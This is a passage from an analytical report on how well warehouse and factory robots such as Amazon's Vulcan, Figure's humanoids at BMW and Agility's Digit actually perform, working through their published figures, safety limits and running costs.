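The same division of labour makes Vulcan weak evidence of full autonomy, because its success rates depend on which requests it receives. From January to March 2025, the warehouse assigned Vulcan Pick 6,561 requests that had passed the automatic checks. The robot tried to extract an item in 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of attempts but only 71% of assigned requests. If 80% of all requests had passed the checks, the robot would have completed about 57% of the total.

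Without the checks, the robot failed to find a workable plan for more than 60% of requests. Even with a 91% success rate on the rest, it would have completed at most about 36 requests in 100. Stricter checks could raise that rate without making the robot better at picking. Park and colleagues intend to relax the checks as the system improves. If they do, a constant success rate would indicate progress.

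Vulcan Pick recognises many hard cases automatically, which is a useful ability in itself. But Vulcan Stow needs a person to separate every item from the others in the crate, inspect it and lay it flat. It also works in prepared surroundings, always starting from the same conveyor and reaching into the same kind of pod, so engineers could calculate about 300,000 arm paths in advance. Vulcan therefore scores well on handling unfamiliar objects, but poorly on working in unfamiliar places and on its range of tasks.

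### Blue Jay and FAR-1

In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. On 25 February 2026 it updated the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), to say that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but that the underlying technology will continue to support employees. Amazon gave no reason in the update. The arms may have failed too often, cost too much or fitted badly into the warehouses, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of any particular technical limit. The update came only four months after the launch announcement, which shows that such announcements are weak evidence of lasting use.

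Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics laboratory presented a more general system in December 2026: FAR-1, a neural network with 62 billion parameters. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes it as a shared base for robots that move around and handle objects. FAR-1 takes in text, images and depth maps, and can outline objects, estimate distances and predict how a scene will change. A robot still needs a policy and a controller to turn these outputs into movement.

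The published measurements mostly concern perception. FAR-1 scored 58.1 on a test of outlining objects from text descriptions, against 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. It can produce a short answer within 200 milliseconds of a new camera image, or about five answers a second. That might be fast enough to choose a grasp or notice that an item has slipped, but it is much slower than Vulcan Stow's force control, which runs 500 times a second. The laboratory also reports that FAR-1 outperforms the models behind several existing robot systems, including some for manipulation and navigation.

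Better perception would solve only some of Vulcan's problems. In the Vulcan Pick trial, the robot rejected about 3% of requests because it couldn't identify the product with confidence, and a model like FAR-1 might well help there. It rejected another 8% because it found no grasp without a collision, and 7% because the product lay under or behind something else. To fill many of those requests, the robot would need a different gripper or a way to move the other items first.

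## Figure's humanoids at the BMW plant in Spartanburg

Amazon's robots can leave a difficult item to a person at another station, but a robot that feeds a welding cell on a car line can't skip a difficult part, because the cell needs the same parts for every car. In 2025 Figure AI gave its two-legged humanoid Figure 02 the job of feeding a welding cell at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Both companies have published totals for the work, but not how often the robots failed. The totals still allow rough estimates of how well the robots did.

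### Three panels on a welding fixture

In the plant's body shop, Figure 02 did a job that a worker normally does. It lifted pieces of sheet metal out of their containers and set them down on a welding fixture. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, each cycle involved three parts, which the robot had to place to within 5 mm of their target in two seconds. Ordinary six-axis industrial robots then welded the parts and fed them into the main line.

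A tolerance of 5 mm is loose for an industrial arm. A welding fixture can correct the remaining error, because it typically has pins that fit into holes in the panel and clamps that press the panel into its exact position. BimmerLife's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 flexes upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) describes the robot's target as a pin less than a centimetre wide.

Even a 5 mm tolerance is demanding for a humanoid because, unlike an industrial arm bolted to the floor, it stops in a slightly different place each time. If its body is turned 1 degree from the angle used by its controller, a 600 mm forward reach puts its hands about 10 mm to one side, twice the tolerance. The robot therefore has to measure its position relative to the fixture and correct its feet or arms. Figure's engineers worked on foot placement and hand-eye coordination, and built calibration tools so that different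 robots would perform alike.

Otherwise the job suited a robot well, for the same reasons that body-shop welding does. Figure calls it a "classic pick-and-place task". The body shop was also a favourable setting, which BMW Group says it chose because the shop was already highly automated and its staff had experience with new technology. The novelty was that a walking machine did the work in a space laid out for a person. The job is therefore better evidence about the robot's speed and reliability than about the range of tasks it can do.

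### Published totals and unpublished results

Figure reports that the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday during an 11-month deployment. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s. BMW gives nearly the same totals but puts the period at ten months. BMW's confirmation makes the totals more credible, although both companies had an interest in presenting the project as a success and may have used the same log.

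The robots seem to have loaded one set of three parts per car, since the totals were 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars. A car body typically contains hundreds of stamped parts, so the car total makes the robots' share of the work sound larger than it was.

Figure also set targets for the job, and these are easy to mistake for results.

| Measure | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds | Not published |
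| Loading time after the fixture's door opens | 37 seconds | Not published |
| Cycles with all three parts correctly loaded | Over 99% per shift | Not published |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | Not published |

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure had shared no data on how well the robots met these goals. The website Live in the Future calls the accuracy of over 99% "real, verified", but that number is only the target. Figure presumably has the real numbers, because it mentions having learned from "every intervention logged". That phrase also suggests that the robots didn't always meet the goal of zero interventions.

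Figure's earlier claims were about relative improvements. In a November 2024 post quoted by Robotic Gizmos, the company said Figure 02 was working 400% faster "with a 7x higher success rate". A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the previous rate was at most about 14%. Figure didn't give the new rate in the post.

### The dispute over how much the robots did

Figure and BMW announced their partnership in January 2024. In August, after a first trial, BMW Group (2024) announced a successful test. In the same announcement, BMW said the plant had no Figure robots and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any there.

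In February 2025 Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed in a LinkedIn post about the BMW contract that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". When the journalist Jason Del Rey asked BMW about this, its spokesman Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time, and only outside production hours (Del Rey, 2025, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI...*). The robot was practising picking up and placing parts. It moved into live production some time in March, still as a single robot doing a single task.

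At the end of March, Adcock posted a video of the robot at work and wrote, "This isn't a test". A second Figure robot stood idle beside the first. BMW wouldn't explain what the second robot was for, and Figure didn't answer Del Rey's questions. It may have been waiting to take over when the first one's battery ran down. Assembly Magazine later reported that the project had used two robots.

"End-to-end operations" is hard to reconcile with one robot practising after hours, and BMW was in a good position to know what was happening in its own plant. The word "fleet" is easier to defend, since two robots taking turns might barely count as one. Neither Del Rey nor BMW disputed that the partnership was real.

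The published hours also suggest that regular work lasted less than the full "11 months". Five ten-hour shifts a week for 11 months would total roughly 2,400 hours, but the reported 1,250 hours would fill only 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. Figure refers to "six months of daily runtime" and to a gap of about four months between the first tests at the plant and full deployment. The 11 months therefore probably include several months of testing, followed by about six months of daily work.

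### An average of 150 seconds per cycle

The totals give a rough measure of the robots' speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, so the average runtime per cycle was

(1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds) / 30,000 cycles = 150 seconds

The robots would have completed about 53,600 cycles in the same time if they had worked continuously at the target of 84 seconds per cycle. Their actual output was about 56% of that, or 720 parts per ten-hour shift, compared with the 1,000 placements a day that BimmerLife reported in November 2024, before live production began.

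The average doesn't prove that the robots were too slow, because every cycle could have taken 84 seconds, followed by an average wait of 66 seconds for the fixture to open or the line to restart. Over 30,000 cycles, the waiting would total 550 hours, or nearly four and a half hours per shift. That is a lot of idle time for a car line, but BMW hasn't published how often the line stopped or how many cars came through.

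Alternatively, Figure may have added together the hours of both robots, including time when one was switched on but idle. If only one robot was working at any moment and the idle one accounted for half of the 1,250 hours, the average cycle would be 75 seconds, which is within the target.

The robots may also have been slow at first, but that alone probably can't explain the gap. If they had run at 84 seconds per cycle for the second half of their hours, they would have completed about 26,800 cycles in that half. That would leave only 3,200 for the first half, or nearly 12 minutes per cycle. A slow start could still have contributed, along with waiting, breakdowns and interventions.

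If the line needed a set of parts every 84 seconds throughout, people must have loaded more than 40% of the sets. This possibility matters most for judging whether the robot could replace a worker. A log of cycle times that marked which sets people loaded would show whether this happened.

### Why 99% isn't enough for a faultless shift

A ten-hour shift has room for about 428 cycles of 84 seconds. If 99% of them succeed, about four will fail. If failures are independent, the chance of a shift with no failures is 0.99⁴²⁸, or about 1.4%. A robot that only just met the target would have a shift with no failures about once in 15 weeks.

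| Cycles that succeed | Expected failures per shift | Chance of a faultless shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 99.5% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 99.84% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 65% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

For a 50% chance of a shift without failures, p has to be about 99.84%, the 428th root of 0.5. To improve from 99% to 99.84%, the robot has to eliminate five of every six failures.

The robot has to place all three parts correctly in each cycle, so a 99% success rate per cycle requires about 99.67% per part. Placing a part involves several steps, such as finding it, gripping it and lining it up with the fixture, and each step has to succeed even more often.

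In practice failures aren't fully independent. A bent rack or a badly calibrated camera might spoil 20 cycles in one morning and none for the rest of the week. When failures cluster like this, more shifts have no failures at the same average success rate, but the bad shifts have more of them.

Figure's targets of 99% correct placement and zero interventions are compatible only if the robot can usually correct its own mistakes. If 1% of placements go wrong at first, the robot would have to notice and correct about 84% of these errors itself to have an even chance of finishing a shift without help. It would also have to do so within the 37 seconds allowed for loading. But if Figure counted a cycle as a failure only after the robot had tried again, the placement target would allow about four uncorrected failures a shift, which would probably mean missing the zero-intervention target.

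The Spartanburg log would be large enough to measure the robots' reliability. With 30,000 cycles and a true success rate near 99%, the margin of error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Few tests of humanoids involve nearly as many attempts, which makes the missing result more regrettable. Success on an unchanging job would also be weak evidence of how Figure's robots perform in new surroundings, where they do much worse. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

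### Failures in the forearm

Hardware failures caused some stoppages, regardless of how well the robot could see or plan. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and says the forearm failed most often.

A humanoid's forearm is difficult to build because motors, electronics and cables have to fit into a small space. Figure 02's wrist could move in three directions, and its motors gave off heat. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors, and a fault in the board could disable the whole wrist. The forearm also contained cables that flexed as the joints moved. Repeated bending can break a wire inside its insulation, and the fault may come and go with the arm's position, which makes it hard to find.

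For the next model, Figure 03, the engineers removed both the board and the moving cables. Each wrist's motor controller now communicates directly with the main computer. This should make failures less likely, because a wrist needs all its connections to work. For example, if a wrist has ten connections and each has a 99.5% chance of surviving a month of work, the chance that all ten survive is about 95%. With five connections, it is about 97.5%. Figure expects the new design to be more reliable and easier to cool, but hasn't published failure rates for either version.

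Months on a factory floor revealed a weak point that a short demonstration probably would not have. But 1,250 hours is brief by industrial standards. An ordinary industrial arm working the same shifts for 12 years, the service life that IFR assumes, would run for about 31,000 hours, or 25 times as long. Slower wear in a humanoid's gears, joints and fingers may not have had time to appear. Figure has since retired the Figure 02 fleet, so longer-term evidence will have to come from later models.

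### Figure 03 and parts sequencing

Figure returned to Spartanburg in June 2026 to do a different job in a different building. BMW Group (2026) describes the new task as sequencing. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and Figure 03 picks them out and sorts them into a trolley. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly line, where workers receive the parts in the order they need them. The order matters because successive cars may have different options.

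Sequencing is harder than loading the welding fixture. According to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, parts may be shifted, turned or partly hidden in their containers, so a fixed series of movements won't work reliably. The robot has to handle thin-walled parts with both hands, step sideways to reach the right slot and pull a heavy cart. A vision-language-action model called Helix 02 controls its hands, arms, torso and feet together. The new robot also has touch sensors, as well as cameras in its palms that can help when its hands block the view from its head.

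In this task, a part in the wrong slot may reach the wrong car, and the chance of filling a whole trolley correctly falls as the number of slots grows. With 20 slots and a 99% success rate per part, only about 82% of trolleys would be entirely correct. But a trolley filled well in advance acts as a buffer. If the robot stops for five minutes, assembly may be able to carry on, whereas a welding cell without its next panel has to wait.

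Figure claims, probably too strongly, that neither traditional fixed automation nor a six-axis arm could feasibly do this work. Amazon's arms already pick from jumbled bins using cameras, and BMW uses automated vehicles to move parts around its plants. A wheeled machine with two arms might do the whole job. The humanoid's advantage, if it has one, would be that BMW could put it in a workplace designed for people without rebuilding much of it. Neither company has published what the installation cost or how much the workplace had to change.

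The project is at an earlier stage than some headlines suggest. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) uses "deploys", but BMW announced that Figure "demonstrates" the robots in a new use case and that Figure 03 "will now start" at the plant. BMW calls the new work a project and uses "pilot" for the completed work with Figure 02. Figure calls the new work the "first demonstration" of a logistics task at Spartanburg.

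A BMW spokesperson said in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that BMW is integrating Figure 03 into real logistics processes, but that the aim for now is to validate the application and gain experience. BMW isn't giving target numbers for future robots. This fits a demonstration or an early test better than production use. Neither BMW nor Figure has published the number of parts sorted, the error rate or the hours worked.

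Figure 03 can work for four to five hours before it has to charge, so covering one workstation without a break takes at least two robots, with one taking over while the other charges. That makes it harder to recover their cost. The robots charge wirelessly, which could spare people the work of plugging them in.

### The wheeled humanoid in Leipzig

BMW is also testing AEON, a humanoid made by Hexagon Robotics, at its Leipzig plant in Germany. It announced this separate pilot project on 27 February 2026. AEON is 1.65 m tall and weighs 60 kg, according to Heise's *Pilot project*. Each of its two legs ends in a wheel instead of a foot, so it can roll over flat floors and step when necessary.

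According to the Leipzig announcement, BMW first assesses such a robot on paper and then tries it on real BMW tasks in the maker's laboratory. If that goes well, BMW runs a short trial in a plant, and only then a pilot. AEON had its first trial at Leipzig in December 2025, and BMW planned a second from April 2026. In June the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) that the pilot phase had begun, with work in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

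Hexagon's account shows how loosely companies use the word "production". In *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), published on 12 June, Hexagon Robotics announced that AEON had begun "performing production tasks" at the plant while still training for future work. It also promised that AEON would be "deployed in production" by the end of the year. Battery assembly had not yet moved from BMW's Innovation Garage to the factory floor, and the next phase was to focus on autonomy, robustness and performance. Like BMW and Figure at Spartanburg, Hexagon gave no success rate, cycle time or count of interventions.

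## Agility's Digit in warehouses and parts plants

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has worked under a commercial contract since 2024, while the humanoids at BMW have worked only in trials and pilots. Agility listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, so outsiders can estimate what a humanoid costs to run. However, Agility hasn't published how fast Digit works, which leaves a large gap in the estimate.

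### Totes, baskets and mapped routes

Digit's best-documented job is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO fulfils orders. Wheeled robots bring reusable plastic boxes, called totes, and Digit lifts them off and puts them on a conveyor. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), GXO began with a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024.

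Agility's engineers map a site before Digit starts work and set up each job as a workflow. The workflow specifies where to pick something up, where to put it down and what kind of object it is, but not how each joint should move, as *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* explains. At Flowery Branch, Agility's fleet software coordinates the handover when a mobile robot arrives. Digit then finds the tote with its own sensors, grips it, lifts it and walks to the conveyor. Unlike the arm in the milling cell, which has no camera, Digit can handle a tote that isn't exactly in place, but engineers still decide what it carries and where.

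Lifting is harder for Digit than for an arm bolted to the floor. Digit weighs about 65 kg, so holding an 11 kg load 40 cm in front of its centre of mass moves the combined centre about 6 cm forward, and the robot has to lean back or shift its feet to avoid tipping. Agility develops such skills with conventional control, teleoperated demonstrations and reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error.

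Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, uses Digit at a plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. The robot carries 11 kg baskets of freshly stamped parts from a press to a conveyor belt, taking about a minute per trip. It works two four-hour shifts a day and recharges in between. Agility Robotics (2026) announced in February that Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada had signed a rental agreement after a pilot. Toyota plans to use Digit to handle car parts.

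OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Digit humanoid passes 100000 tote milestone in live GXO implementation* reports that Digit moves totes on and off mobile robots, loads conveyors and stacks containers on the floor at GXO. In each task, Digit lifts a container and puts it down somewhere else. The article relays Agility's argument that these are "multiple unrelated tasks", which the company regards as evidence of a general-purpose robot. In testimony to the US Senate, Agility more modestly described what it offers customers as a solution for "repetitive material handling tasks".

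### Robots, totes and operating hours

Few Digits work at any one site. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) compares the counts from Agility and its customers.

| Customer | Digit's job | Number of Digits |
|---|---|---|
| GXO, Flowery Branch | Moving totes between mobile robots and conveyors | 3 |
| Schaeffler, US plants | Carrying baskets of parts | 3 according to Schaeffler, 8 according to Agility |
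| Toyota Canada | Handling car parts | 7 contracted, 3 being installed in April 2026 |

Digit had moved 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch by November 2025, about 17 months after regular work began. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), calculates an average of 196 totes a day for the whole site. Counting only weekdays, the average is about 270. If three robots shared the work throughout, each moved an average of 65 to 90 totes a day, which would take 65 to 90 minutes at one tote a minute.

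As at BMW, waiting may explain much of the low average, and GXO may have started with fewer than three robots. Even so, "more than 100,000" is a small total for a warehouse. GXO repeated that figure in October 2026 without publishing an update.

Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". At 196 totes a day, that would mean about four errors a day there. Neither company has published what counts as an error, how many totes Digit moves per hour or how often a person has to help.

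Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customer programmes, equivalent to about 31 robots working eight hours every weekday for a year. The robots at GXO and Schaeffler probably account for only part of this total. On the same schedule, GXO's three robots, running since June 2024, and Schaeffler's supposed eight, running since November 2024, would have logged about 37,000 hours by May 2026. The remainder may come from longer days, other customers or earlier pilots. The number of sites is also unclear. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that Agility has deployed Digit at nine sites, but Nexithon Technologies describes the nine as "committed" facilities.

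The accounts suggest that customers paid full price for few of these hours. Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, that would cover only three or four robots for six months. Agility earns no rent on the Digits that customers bought, but heavily discounted or free trials probably explain much of the shortfall in revenue.

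In August 2026, GXO reported 45 humanoid pilots with various suppliers and no humanoids in production, according to a second 钛媒体 article, *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”* (2026). Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said GXO had not yet earned a return on them and expected to wait a couple of years for one. GXO still plans to put Digit into two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027, most plausibly to gain experience before the robots improve. Even so, a repeat order from a company that knows the robot's faults is better evidence of Digit's usefulness than a first order.

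### The order for 1,000 robots

Agility reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit v5, its next model. GeekWire found in the fine print that the whole amount comes from a three-year contract to rent 1,000 robots to one undisclosed customer. The contract depends on milestones and on features that Digit v5 doesn't yet have. Agility describes the customer as a related party, meaning one with a financial or other close connection to the company.

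The sum matches the rental price, since $300 million divided by 1,000 robots and three years is $100,000 per robot per year. The customer will effectively pay less, because it also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) for each working robot. According to 钛媒体, each use that Digit v5 masters unlocks another batch of robots, and the two companies still have to agree on a throughput target for each use. Agility had built only about ten Digit v5 robots by November 2026 and plans to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027. The order is evidence that a buyer would want 1,000 such robots if they worked well enough.

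### Why cutting the power doesn't make Digit safe

When someone opens the gate of a robot cell, a switch cuts power to the arm's motors. Springs then close the brakes on its joints, and the arm stays where it is. This works even if the computer has crashed or a sensor has failed, because the brakes need power only to stay open.

A standing Digit needs its motors to stay upright. It is always leaning slightly in one direction or another, and the motors keep correcting the lean. In the simplest model, with all of the robot's mass at height h on top of a stiff leg, the lean θ grows as

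θ̈ = (g/h) sin θ

where θ̈ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The further the robot leans, the faster it falls. If h is 1 m and the robot is leaning by 1 degree when the power goes off, it hits the floor about 1.7 seconds later. From 5 degrees, it takes about 1.2 seconds. Locking the joints wouldn't help, because the robot would topple in one piece.

Digit v5 will weigh 129 kg and stand 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is 1 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,300 joules, as much as a 26 kg sack dropped from five metres. The robot may also be holding a 23 kg load when it falls.

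A balancing robot can make a controlled stop. When it detects a person, it stops walking, sits down and only then switches off its motors. But for a second or two, its safety depends on its sensors, computer, battery and leg motors all working. If the robot needs to stop because one of these has failed, it may be unable to sit down.

This also affects how far away people have to stay. A simple version of the safe distance is

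S = vt + r

where v is a person's walking speed, t is the time the robot takes to detect the person and become safe, and r is how far the robot can reach in that time. Suppose v is 1.6 m/s. An arm that stops within 0.5 seconds and moves 0.3 m while stopping needs a distance of 1.1 m. A humanoid that takes 2.2 seconds to detect someone and sit down, and could fall its full height of 1.8 m in any direction, needs about 5.3 m. In a warehouse aisle, such a robot would have to sit down whenever anyone walked past. If it stayed on its feet instead, it would get more work done, but the people passing would be within reach of a fall.

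The Digits now at work can't detect people, so customers keep them behind barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, described them as "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If those are feet, 150 robots would need about 2,800 square metres of enclosures. The walls also stop the robot from walking to other jobs, which is the main purpose of its legs.

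Agility may have lost a large customer because Digit had to be kept apart from workers. Amazon, an investor in the company, tested two Digits moving empty totes at a warehouse near Seattle in 2023. According to 钛媒体, the robots could do the job, but only in an area separate from the staff. When the two companies discussed using more of them, Amazon pointed out that safety certification of its own wheeled robots had taken three or four years, and asked how a robot that has to balance could pass. Agility says it has completed its pilots with Amazon and hopes to work with it again once the new model is out. Hurst, Agility's co-founder, called safety "the biggest blocker to adoption" in Demaitre's *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (2026).

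### Standards and "cooperative safety"

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2, which is more relevant to a Digit in a warehouse, covers the complete application, including the tools, the cell and any work that people do near the robot. It allows a robot to share space with people if, for example, the system keeps a monitored distance from them or limits the force of any contact. These methods suit an arm that can stop and stay in place, but Digit could fall on someone, and limiting the force of its hands wouldn't limit the force of the fall.

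ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It was still unfinished in 2026. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, which gets the standard's number slightly wrong, gives a rough estimate of three to four years until ratification. Until then, IIoT World notes, each customer has to work out its own safety arrangements. New Market Pitch also reports that a recognised US testing laboratory passed Digit in a field inspection at a customer's site in November 2025, but Digit was still working in a segregated area, so the inspection doesn't show that it can work safely among people.

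Agility calls its approach "cooperative safety". Digit v5 is meant to detect people, warn them with lights and sounds before it moves, and then avoid them, stop or sit down, depending on the situation. A separate onboard safety controller can intervene even if the robot loses its network connection. The design addresses the right problem because it doesn't rely on cutting the power while the robot is standing, but it is still a development goal. Agility hasn't published how often the robot misses a person, how long it takes to sit down with a full load, or how often it falls because of a fault, all of which a customer would need to know to judge the design.

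### The cost of a useful hour

According to Agility's filing, a customer can rent a Digit v5 for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Buying one costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and upkeep. Over five years, renting costs $535,000 and buying costs about $400,000, but buying is cheaper only if the robot remains useful for long enough. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) notes that Agility wrote down $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, most likely earlier robots that had lost their value before reaching five years.

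What matters to a customer is the cost of getting as much work done as a person does in an hour:

cost per useful hour = (P/H + ws)/k

Here P is the monthly payment, H is the number of hours the robot runs each month, w is the hourly cost of a worker, s is the amount of human supervision per robot-hour, and k is the robot's output relative to a worker's, after failures and stoppages.

Spreading the deployment fee over a three-year contract brings P to about $9,200. Sankar puts the full cost of a warehouse worker, including taxes and benefits or an agency's fee, at $24 to $28 an hour, so w can be $26. If one person looks after ten robots, s is 0.1.

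| Robot's schedule | Cost per hour of running | Cost per useful hour at half a worker's speed | Speed needed to match a worker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift, weekdays | $56 | $111 | 2.1 times a worker's |
| Two 8-hour shifts, weekdays | $29 | $58 | 1.1 times |
| 20 hours a day, every day | $18 | $35 | 0.7 times |

Digit would have to be more than twice as fast as a person to break even on one shift a day. If it ran 20 hours a day, it could be almost a third slower than a person and still break even. Agility's own comparison uses a higher labour cost of $30.50 an hour, at which a robot as fast as a worker would just about break even on two shifts.

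Digit v5's battery is designed to run for 90 minutes and charge in nine, which would allow almost 22 hours of work a day, compared with about 16 for the current model. But a warehouse that runs only one shift in a quiet month pays the same rent without using the other hours. Supervision can also cost more than the table assumes. At a site with only three robots, one full-time attendant would add almost $9 to the cost of each robot-hour.

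Digit's speed is the biggest unknown. 钛媒体 estimates that Digit currently costs two to seven times as much as a person for the same work, assuming it works at a fifth to a fifteenth of human speed. These speeds are guesses based on the average number of totes at GXO, an average that includes time spent waiting. Even at half a worker's speed, Digit is too expensive on every schedule in the table.

The comparison is more favourable at Schaeffler's plant, where Agility put the cost of Digit at $10 to $25 an hour and an entry-level job pays $20. At the published rent, Digit would have to work 340 hours a month to cost $25 an hour, nearly twice what its two four-hour shifts provide on weekdays. To cost $10 an hour, it would have to work 850 hours, more than the roughly 730 hours in a month. The range is much closer to Agility's own costs than to the rent. According to Sankar's reading of the filing,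 Agility expects to spend about $240,000 on building, installing and servicing each Digit v5 over five years, or $23 an hour on one shift and $12 on two. Schaeffler may also have a different price, since it is an investor in Agility.

The $20 wage also excludes taxes and benefits, and the comparison omits the robot's enclosure, its supervision and any difference in speed. Schaeffler may not have saved the wage, because the person who used to carry the baskets moved to another job at the plant. Hurst has said that Agility sets the rent at "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). A rent close to a worker's pay therefore reflects how Agility chose its price, and isn't evidence that Digit does as much work as a person.

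### Would wheels or a conveyor do?

At Schaeffler, Digit carries the same kind of basket between the same two places all day. A short conveyor could probably do this faster and with less maintenance, if there is room for it and the press stays where it is. At GXO, a mobile robot with powered rollers on top could pass a tote straight to a conveyor of the same height. GXO would have to replace or modify its mobile robots to do this, whereas Digit can start work with the existing ones.

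Live in the Future estimates a cost of $0.53 per move for a humanoid like Digit, $0.60 for a worker and $0.035 for a purpose-built mobile robot. The gap between humanoid and worker is too small to mean much, because the calculation assumes that the humanoid makes 60 moves an hour and the worker 45. If the humanoid made only 30, its cost would double to about $1.05. The mobile robot's figure is for picking items, not moving totes, but it is about a fifteenth of the humanoid's, so the mobile robot would still be cheaper even if moving totes cost several times as much as picking items.

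The best argument for a humanoid is that, unlike a conveyor, it could do several jobs. It might move totes in the morning, unload pallets in the afternoon and feed a machine at night, which would help keep it busy for the 20 hours a day that make its rent affordable. But the robot would have to work safely outside its enclosure and learn new jobs without weeks of engineering, and Agility has yet to demonstrate either at a customer's site.

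A robot doing Digit's work might not need legs. A wheeled base with the robot's centre of mass well inside its footprint stays upright when the power goes off. Braking won't tip it over if its deceleration stays below gd/h, where g is gravitational acceleration, d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the base, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With d at 0.3 m and h at 1 m, the limit is about 2.9 m/s², so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s could stop in about 0.4 m. This stability makes a wheeled robot much easier to certify for work near people. Legs are better on stairs and among clutter, but warehouses and parts plants mostly have flat floors, and they usually have to accommodate carts and forklifts anyway.

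### The wheeled HMND 01 at Siemens

A trial at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, supports the case for wheels. The British company Humanoid tested its HMND 01, which has a wheeled base, on a job very similar to Digit's. The robot took totes from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down where workers could collect them. After developing the system in-house, Humanoid ran it at the factory for two weeks. Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026) reports that it met all its targets:

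- 60 tote moves an hour, with totes of two sizes
- more than 90% success at picking and placing
- more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work
- more than eight hours of uptime

Siemens and Humanoid published a rate per hour, which Agility and GXO have not done after more than two years of work. But they reported only that their robot met or exceeded its targets, so its actual averages and the number of attempts are unknown. A 90% success rate would be poor in production, because at 60 attempts an hour it means a failure every ten minutes on average. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the chance of 30 successes in a row, enough for half an hour of work, would be only about 4%. Either the robot did considerably better than 90%, or it recovered from some failures by itself.

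The 98% that Agility reports for Digit looks better, but the two companies may count failures differently, and the 98% covers only the time Digit was on task. Two weeks is also too short to reveal how often the machine breaks down. The trial shows that a wheeled humanoid can do this job at a useful speed for short periods.

### GXO's plan for 1,000 Apollos

GXO is also working with Apptronik, an American company whose humanoid is called Apollo. In November 2026 the two companies announced that they intended to deploy up to 1,000 Apollos over four years. The agreement is a letter of intent, and the rollout depends on the results of trials. The trials begin in 2027, and the robots have to meet agreed targets for safety, productivity and operations, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If they do, the first deployment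 would follow in North America in late 2027.

The planned trials cover more kinds of work than Digit does now, including picking individual goods, packing and sorting as well as moving totes. Nexithon Technologies reports that Apptronik and GXO have evaluated Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site, but without success rates, it is unclear how well Apollo performed. Picking and packing are also much harder than carrying totes, as Amazon's failure counts illustrate.

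GXO has a third supplier, Reflex Robotics, and can compare all three companies' robots in its own warehouses. It hasn't committed to legged robots, a single maker or a fixed number of robots. If GXO published totes per hour, interventions and cost for each robot on the same job, the results would settle much of the argument about Digit's economics.

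## Humanoid shipments and what the robots are used for

GXO's plan for Apollo covers up to 1,000 robots over four years. Humanoid makers worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese, now together ship more than that in an average week. Most of these robots go to stages, laboratories, classrooms, visitor attractions and centres that record training data. Far fewer go to factories and warehouses, and makers have published results for only a few factory or warehouse jobs.

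### Five counts of the same market

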